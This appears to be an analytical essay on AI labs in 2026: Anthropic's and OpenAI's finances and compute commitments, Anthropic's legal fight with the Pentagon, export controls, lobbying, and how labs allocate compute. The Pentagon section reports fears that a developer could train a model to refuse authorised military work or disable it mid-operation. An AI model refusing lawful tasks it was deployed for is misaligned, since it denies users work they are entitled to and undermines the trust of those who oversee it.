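Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October covered the period to the end of June, and the company added third-quarter figures a week later. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and compute spending of $5.6 billion, for research and customers together, or a little over two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute. *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $8.9 billion for compute and infrastructure in the whole first half, which implies only about $1.40 of revenue per dollar of compute in the first quarter.

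In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributed the change to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost much more than the same capacity would have on long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

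Anthropic's net loss for the quarter looks far worse, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised to the noteholders. Accounting rules count that increase as a cost, even though the company paid out no cash. Cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, by $3.9 billion on Mowshowitz's reading. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line.

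Anthropic raised more money because of the computing power it has agreed to buy. It left the total blank in its October filing, so early readers made their own estimates, which ranged from $542 billion to Mowshowitz's roughly $800 billion. The company then put the total at $895.4 billion and, on 10 November, at $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

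Anthropic may end up paying more or less than the total. The total includes $213.8 billion that is conditional or open to termination and may never fall due. It leaves out another $150–175 billion of expected payments because the contracts don't fix a dollar amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The firmest part may be the minimum payments to three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, payable as the companies deliver the capacity.

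Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Usage charges made up about 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their usage at will. Kahn reports that in June customers had contracted for $10.8 billion of future revenue, which was less than Anthropic earned in that quarter and just over 1 per cent of its own commitments. The company is offering discounts to businesses that sign for several years with a fixed minimum. So far its customers have mostly bought more, and those it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September.

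### The share sale

Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares in its IPO at $70 to $78 each but ultimately offered 980 million at $83, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81 billion, about $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders. The banks then used an option to buy more shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, the largest initial share sale on record, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Some press reports give a total of more than $100 billion, perhaps because they include a separate $26 billion placement that Anthropic planned alongside the listing.

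With the new money, Anthropic should have well over $200 billion available, about three times the payments due in the first year, so it is in little danger of missing a payment soon. The later years are harder, because its commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, while its annualized third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion. To keep bringing in two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on compute, Anthropic would need about $235 billion of revenue a year, roughly three and a half times the third-quarter rate. That isn't much growth by the company's recent standards, but revenue would also have to stay at that level.

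Investors in Anthropic paid a price that reflects their expectation of a lot of growth. Reuters calculated that the company's valuation was about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI expects to pay out $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) attributes this figure to people familiar with the company's finances. It is about 80 per cent higher than OpenAI had forecast. Revenue for the year should be about $35 billion, less than the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said it would spend on compute alone.

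*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI forecasts its revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027 and that it will still burn $40 billion in cash. In a July presentation, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, but that projection may already be out of date because spending sped up in the second half of the year. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a July report that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres.

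| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion (filed) | $10 billion (reported) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion (filed) | $13.5 billion (reported) |
| Cash flow | +$3.9 billion, first half of 2026 (filed) | −$45 billion, all of 2026 (reported forecast) |
| Commitments | $900.9 billion, to 2045 (filed) | More than $665 billion, as of July (reported) |
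| Latest fundraising | $93.5 billion from its listing (reported) | $11 billion of a $20 billion target (reported) |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at listing | $1.25 trillion in the current round (reported) |

OpenAI spent about $2.35 in the third quarter for each dollar of revenue, and Anthropic about $1.03. OpenAI is therefore far more dependent on investors, who became harder to persuade in the autumn. In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Citing the Financial Times, Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that weak demand led the company to cut its target to $20 billion, and that investors complained that its accounts were opaque and that it was spending too fast. They also remembered that in September it had put its annualised revenue at $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier.

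By 6 November investors had paid in $11 billion. In early December the round was still open, and OpenAI had given them more time.

OpenAI probably won't run out of money soon. The $122 billion it raised in March is more than the $85 billion it expects to burn in 2026 and 2027 together, provided investors have paid all of it. Its growth has also picked up since June, when it released a stronger model, and sales to businesses have more than doubled in a year. But if it can't easily raise $20 billion, it will struggle to finance hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments unless it grows as much as it has forecast.

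### Ordering years ahead

Labs order compute so far ahead that they have to guess how much they will be able to pay for. Amodei warned Patel in February 2026 that a lab could go bankrupt if it got this guess slightly wrong. Very fast growth makes the problem much worse. If a firm growing 10 per cent a year reaches its sales target a year late, it is about 9 per cent short when the bills arrive. A lab growing tenfold a year would be 90 per cent short after the same delay.

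The decision resembles what operations researchers call the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The version here is this text's own illustration, with invented numbers. A lab orders q units of compute for a future year. It pays c for each unit, used or not, and earns r from each unit that customers use. One more unit costs c for certain and earns r only if demand is greater than q. The lab should keep adding units until the expected gain from the last one equals its cost, which happens when r × P(demand greater than q) = c. Rearranged, the best order satisfies

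P(demand at most q) = 1 − c/r.

If r = 1.5c, the right-hand side is one-third, so the lab should order an amount that demand has a two-thirds chance of exceeding. If r = 3c, the right-hand side is two-thirds, and demand should have only a one-third chance of exceeding the order. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300 units. The best order is then 100 units in the first case and 200 in the second, although average demand is 150 in both. A lab with low margins should therefore expect to turn customers away in most years, while a lab with high margins should expect to have idle chips.

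The formula treats losing a dollar as no worse than failing to earn one. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb its losses, but a lab that can't pay its bills also loses all its future profits. In the earlier case of r = 3c, a lab with savings of 50c that orders 200 units can't pay for them if demand is below 50, which has a probability of one in six. Each extra unit raises the demand the lab needs to survive by a third of a unit, which adds 1/900 to the probability of ruin. If survival is worth 600c in later profits, each extra unit therefore adds an expected loss of about 0.67c. Including this loss in the price the lab pays per unit lowers the best order from 200 units to about 133, and the probability of ruin from 17 per cent to about 9.

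Shareholders might not be this careful. They can't lose more than they invested, and if the lab fails, its suppliers and lenders bear some of the loss. A lab with little left to lose could reasonably gamble on a larger order.

A lab can also correct a bad order afterwards. If it can buy extra compute late for 2c, a shortage costs it only the higher price, so the best advance order (ignoring bankruptcy) falls from 200 units to 150. If it can instead rent out idle chips for 0.5c, the best order rises to 240. I expect renting out chips to work less well in practice, since a fall in demand for AI would leave other labs with idle chips at the same time.

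Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute was about 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.1 in the second. With those ratios, the formula gives orders at roughly the 29th and 52nd percentiles of expected demand, so a lab ordering two years ahead would have to guess its margins as well as its demand. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. This is more cautious than the formula but less extreme than it sounds, because a lab can survive low demand while owning more chips than that demand requires. In the illustration, the 10th percentile is 30 units, and a lab with r = 3c and savings of 50c could order 140 units and still pay its bills at that level of demand.

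### The case for ordering more

Critics of this caution argue that a lab that orders too little computing power loses customers to competitors with spare capacity. Amodei acknowledges this risk, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly supports the argument. The company rationed access in the spring, rented compute from a rival, and paid heavily for short-term compute in the summer. Its quarterly revenue growth then fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, while OpenAI's growth sped up.

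It is much harder to show that customers left because of the shortage, since the accounts don't separate those who left over usage limits from those who left for a better model. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's weaker third quarter mainly on its models, some of which users disliked, and on a strong release from OpenAI.

The extra cost of buying compute late is easier to estimate. If short-term capacity cost twice as much as long-term capacity, Anthropic paid an extra $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or about 15 per cent of its revenue. With $146.6 billion available, Anthropic can survive that, but it might not survive several years of paying for unused chips. The evidence so far therefore favours Amodei's caution, at least for a lab that can still buy compute late. If none were for sale, ordering too little would do much more harm.

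Anthropic has become less cautious about the size of its orders. Its commitments total $900.9 billion, more than thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue, though it has spread the payments over almost two decades.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini reports that suppliers could also provide further financing of up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. OpenAI's backers in March included Nvidia and Amazon, which also supply the industry with chips and data centres.

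The worry is that this money returns to the company that invested it. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company can report $10 billion of revenue and still own its shares in the lab. Both businesses appear to be growing, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Investors who mistake this for independent demand may finance more data centres than the lab's customers can support. Amazon's credit line raises a similar concern, because Amazon could in effect lend Anthropic the money to pay Amazon's bills.

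Circular funding also concentrates losses. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose the value of its stake, perhaps some of its loans, and a customer that owes it $121.3 billion over the coming years. Broadcom might have to honor its guarantees just as orders for its chips collapsed.

Circular financing looks like a fairly small part of Anthropic's business. Its revenue in the second quarter was twice its compute bill. Its customers include its suppliers, but also more than 11,900 others that each spent at least $100,000 in the past year. The potential financing from Google is about a sixth of what Anthropic has promised to pay Google, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere. Circular financing is more of a concern for OpenAI, because its costs are more than twice its revenue and investors must cover the gap. Some of those investors are also its suppliers.

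Supplier financing can help a lab in trouble, because a supplier that owns part of its customer has a good reason to accept late payment, whereas an ordinary landlord might cut off the power. But a supplier that competes with the lab also learns a lot about its plans and may keep scarce chips for its own models. Anthropic warns investors of both risks. It has started to lease dedicated data centres through other partners, partly to depend less on its rivals, and the rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. It will still rely heavily on a supplier's money, because Broadcom is the largest potential source of finance among its infrastructure partners.

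### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Krudy reports that markets were volatile in the weeks before Anthropic's listing because investors wondered whether valuations had risen too far too fast. Investors also doubted that AI spending would pay off soon enough. Ortutay adds that they feared tighter regulation after the Democrats' election victories and that the removal of Nvidia's chief executive unsettled them. Several technology companies withdrew plans to list.

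Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 19 November, when American share indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). They fell about 10 per cent the next day and dropped below the offer price of $83 on 24 November, as Dina reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). They were slightly below $83 on 3 December but rose 11 per cent on 4 December to close at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

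These swings make little difference to what Anthropic pays for new capital. To raise another $10 billion, it would issue about 103 million shares at $97 or 120 million at $83, well under 1 per cent of the company either way. OpenAI's lower valuation isn't very costly in itself either. At $1.25 trillion rather than $1.4 trillion, it gives up about 12 per cent more of the company for each dollar raised. Its larger problem is that too few investors want to buy at that price. Two investors told the Financial Times that unless the mood improves quickly, OpenAI may have to list at a lower valuation.

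Debt has become more expensive for the whole industry. Ortutay attributes this partly to fears of inflation and partly to the enormous sums that AI companies need, which have made lenders doubt that they will be repaid. OpenAI pays even more because it has no rating from the major credit agencies. Each additional percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt costs $1 billion a year. Labs that rent computing power are also affected, because the companies they rent from borrow to build and will try to recover the interest through higher rent on new contracts.

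Labs should order less compute when borrowing becomes more expensive. In the illustration with r = 3c, a 20 per cent rise in the cost of a unit reduces the best order from 200 units to 180, even without any risk of bankruptcy. A lab with small savings would have to cut its order further. Anthropic has just added about $90 billion to its reserves and can wait for better terms, whereas OpenAI plans to borrow and to go public in 2027, and needs lenders and shareholders to be more willing to fund it by then.

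## Political influence and access to government

Governments can delay a lab's chip supplies, permits and sales, however much money the lab has, and they are also customers. A lab therefore needs officials to tolerate it, and it does better if they want its products or listen to its advice.

Government contracts bring labs little money. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. At $100 million a year, that is about 0.15 per cent of the company's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the government can also put pressure on a lab's private customers, many of which sell to the military, and stop a lab from serving foreigners, both of which it tried with Anthropic in 2026.

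### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The history of the dispute comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not technically enforce these limits or see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon cleared Claude for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

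In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

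On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would let the government compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

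Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day. Within a week the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun to cut Anthropic off, and Hegseth had formally designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws.

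Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also objected that the company wanted a say in operational decisions. By his account, its leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

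Outside the government, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for operations that depend on its technology when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a more modest concern than sabotage and is easier to defend.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March, challenging one law in each court. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures before the end of March, as reported in CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had such access. Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to punish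 a critic, which the First Amendment forbids. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing authorised work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic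 a supply chain risk* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority took seriously the possibility that an over-constrained model could shut down during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

The finding that Anthropic can't change a model once it is installed doesn't fully answer Katsas, who was worried about how Anthropic might build Claude. Anthropic trains each new version and could in principle train one to refuse certain military work. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new model before they use it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would miss such a change. Secret sabotage therefore looks unlikely. Claude might still refuse a lawful order because of how Anthropic openly trained it, which could reasonably worry a military user. The Pentagon could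 have dealt with that by changing supplier, which nobody disputes it was free to do.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". CCIA, a technology trade group, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what makes them a supply chain risk. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive,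 which is a small sample for a forecast.

A victory might not bring back much military business. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and promised never again to rely on one AI provider. Vincent (2026) reported that in September officials expected to move the remaining classified work by October.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The loss is hard to see in its accounts, since revenue more than doubled the following quarter. Lin's injunction may explain this, because it stopped Hegseth's order to contractors within a month, before many companies had to choose between Anthropic and the military. If the order had stood, it could have cost Anthropic far more than losing all its federal contracts.

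### The export order

Parts of the government were still courting Anthropic while the Pentagon was removing Claude. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it first offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials ten days after the announcement. Lin cites press reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

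On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which his department can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign staff. The order led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

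It was reasonable to fear that foreign spies would misuse a model that is good at finding security flaws, but the legal basis for the order was weaker. Export law usually covers the transfer of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes extending it to the mere use of a model as unprecedented. The government soon relented, so the courts did not have to settle the question. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and two weeks after the order Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos, as Reddie (2026) recounts. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining restrictions after reviewing its security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

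The interruption lasted 18 days. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had backed Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, argued that even short delays matter because a lab recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that period lasts three months, 18 days is a fifth of it. Ball was more worried about investment, because developers are building data centres on the assumption that American labs can sell to the whole world, and few would finance one to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government. A rule restricting a lab's customers can therefore eventually reduce its supply of computing power.

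| Government action | Effect on Anthropic | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Ended federal use of its products | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Barred them from any business with it | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under the law at issue in California | Excluded it from national security systems | Lin struck it down in August |
| Designation under the law at issue in Washington | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon work | In force; request for rehearing pending in late November |
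| Commerce Department's export order | Required a licence for foreigners to use Mythos and Fable | Withdrawn on 30 June |

In June, when Anthropic was preparing to list, a cloud-computing analyst told Fortune, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." Investors noticed the risk too, but in November they still paid more for the shares than the company had first asked.

### Lobbying and elections

Labs also try to influence regulation. In 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose more about safety. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure is no longer enough. He proposes a system like the one for aircraft, in which outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government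 could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism. A lab might want such protections because, in the case of the June export order, one letter from a cabinet secretary was enough to take two models off the market.

Amodei promises "substantial financial backing" for these proposals. The labs have spent little on lobbying by their standards. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million in federal lobbying for 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic disclosed $720,000, up from $280,000. Election spending is much larger. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that favors light national rules over state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action,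 a group that supports AI safeguards.

Anthropic spent about that much on compute every eight hours in the second quarter of 2026, so money is unlikely to limit what a leading lab does in politics. The risk of making enemies probably matters more. In a memo to staff that The Information published in March, Amodei said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported regulation. The government's lawyers later cited the memo against the company.

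### Opposition to data centres

Labs also need local influence, because local officials can refuse or delay a data centre. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects that failed or stalled amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of these projects will have had other problems too, so opposition may not have been the only cause.

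Many people complain that data centres raise everyone's electricity bills. Amodei thinks AI companies should cover such increases, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. He also thinks hostility to data centres mostly expresses wider fears about AI and the economy. If he is right, paying for the increases will not end the opposition. But some neighbours object to the sites themselves. xAI ran gas turbines without air permits at Colossus 1 in Memphis, arguing that temporary turbines were exempt. Residents and environmental groups complained about pollution, and county health officials granted permits for 15 turbines in July 2025. Anthropic now rents that data centre, so it depends on SpaceX's relations with Memphis as well as its own reputation.

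### The "race to the top"

Amodei also wants to influence other labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company that takes safety seriously can make the whole industry safer by building leading models itself. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other labs can use them. It also adopts practices that attract good researchers, which gives competitors a reason to match them. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

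In his view, a lab that is behind can still do some of this, but the leader has more influence. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. This drawback is serious because rivals copy capabilities as well as safety practices, and they reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic puts AI that improves AI at the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals otherwise, but a lab with that plan adds to the competitive pressure it hopes to reduce.

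Events in 2026 partly support the idea that governments listen to labs at the frontier. Mythos got Anthropic into the White House less than two months after Trump had told every agency to drop the company. But Hegseth had already praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in February, at the same meeting where he threatened to blacklist Anthropic and said he had many other vendors to choose from. A capable model seems to give a lab much less leverage when officials can buy something similar elsewhere. It can also attract restrictions, as Mythos did in June.

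Whether Anthropic does more good than harm by staying at the frontier depends largely on how fast other labs would have moved without it. Amodei, its chief executive, believes that stopping is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build the technology first. If he is right, one careful company's withdrawal would delay the technology only slightly. If Anthropic's success has drawn much more money and talent into the race, the case for its strategy is considerably weaker. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, and Amodei is not a neutral judge.

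### Who should set the pace

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies slow down, and set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests advanced models, would have much the same access as employees and would check whether the lab keeps its safety promises.

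In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be the one to decide. He mainly objects that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself and supports government rules mostly where they would require competitors to do what Anthropic already does. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. Karpf would rather existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, held AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

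Karpf is especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that one on equal pay would depend on money from the company's backers. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at Enron. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it.

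Amodei does not want the arrangement to remain voluntary. In his September essay, he asks governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab, and in his November essay he proposes legislation that would also require testing and audits, and limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. A legal requirement would deal with the problem of revocable access, but not that of pay. Karpf's charge of self-interest is fair about testing, since Anthropic already does it and the rule would cost competitors more. The charge is harder to apply to speed limits, which would hold Anthropic back too, though they might also protect its lead.

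Anthropic's willingness to act alone is still limited. According to Mowshowitz, its October prospectus commits the company to the evaluators but makes the rest of the plan depend on the whole industry. A month later, Amodei announced further voluntary steps, which he called a start.

### Whether rivals copy safety practices

Published safety frameworks are probably the best evidence for the race to the top. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to specific dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing labs for such policies, starting with Britain before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example may have influenced the content of the other frameworks more than the decision to publish them.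 Similar frameworks also do not guarantee equally strict safeguards.

It is too early to say the same of embedded evaluators. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, and Amodei says that a later White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. However, praising the proposal is much easier for a rival than giving outsiders free access to its offices.

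The Pentagon dispute is evidence against the theory. Anthropic gave up the Pentagon as a customer rather than drop two restrictions, and OpenAI agreed to supply it the same day. OpenAI reportedly negotiated its own "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in his internal memo as "safety theater". According to Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. Staff pressure is one of the forces Amodei relies on, but OpenAI had already taken the work by then.

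## How a lab divides its computing power

Several groups within a lab compete for its chips. Product teams need them to serve customers. Researchers need them for experiments, many of which are small training runs that test an idea before the lab commits to a large one. A final training run occupies a big block of connected chips for weeks or months. Other teams run existing models to generate practice problems, worked solutions and other artificial training data. The lab's staff also use its models, increasingly as agents that write code or carry out research tasks with little supervision.

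Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it according to how well it did. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, so this stage of training consists largely of inference. Safety research uses the same pool of chips as other research.

### The value of the last chip

A lab gains by moving chips from one use to another until the last chip is worth the same in each. Suppose another thousand chips would earn $10 million serving customers but are worth $15 million in experiments. Moving a thousand chips to experiments then gains the lab $5 million. As it moves more, researchers run out of their best ideas and the lab turns away customers who would have paid more, so the gap closes. If xᵢ is the number of chips in use i and Vᵢ(xᵢ) is the value they produce there, the best division satisfies

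V₁′(x₁) = V₂′(x₂) = … = λ

for every use that gets any chips. Here λ is the value of one more chip to the lab, and so also the most it should pay to rent one. The averages don't matter. A product can bring in billions and still deserve no more chips, if everyone who wants it already has as much as they want.

In practice nobody knows V′ for research. A lab can see within a month what a customer paid, but the benefit of an experiment may appear a year later, in a model that also depends on hundreds of other experiments. Many experiments only show that an idea doesn't work, which saves money later but brings in no revenue. The value of a discovery also depends on how soon competitors make the same discovery. Serving customers has delayed effects too, since a customer the lab turns away may still be using a competitor's model months later.

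Chips aren't perfectly interchangeable. A final training run with half the chips takes about twice as long, and the lab can't sell the model until the run is finished. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini reports that it spent years building software to decide which work runs on which chips and in which cloud. The company values this software for keeping costs down, but the software presumably also makes it easier to move capacity between customers and research.

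### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, to see whether OpenAI was unusual. Both labs had disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

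| Lab | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The research totals for the Chinese labs come from company filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They counted models released about a quarter after the spending, because a lab pays for a model months before customers see it. For each model they used

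cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where peak speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the fraction of it that the chips achieve in practice. They assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For an invented run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800, those ranges give anything from $3.6 million to $16.9 million.

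MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost $5 million or $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, but that figure is too low because the research total still includes the experiments behind them. Followers might devote more of their compute to final runs than leaders do, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work, but two companies are too few to tell. MiniMax fits that expectation and Zhipu doesn't.

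These figures are also shares of spending, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's other research got half as much computation out of each chip-hour as its final runs did, the final runs would still be a small minority of its research computation, at about 17.5 per cent rather than 9.6 per cent.

The size of a final training run is therefore a poor guide to how much a lab spends on research. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, partly because competition discouraged it from taking longer. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

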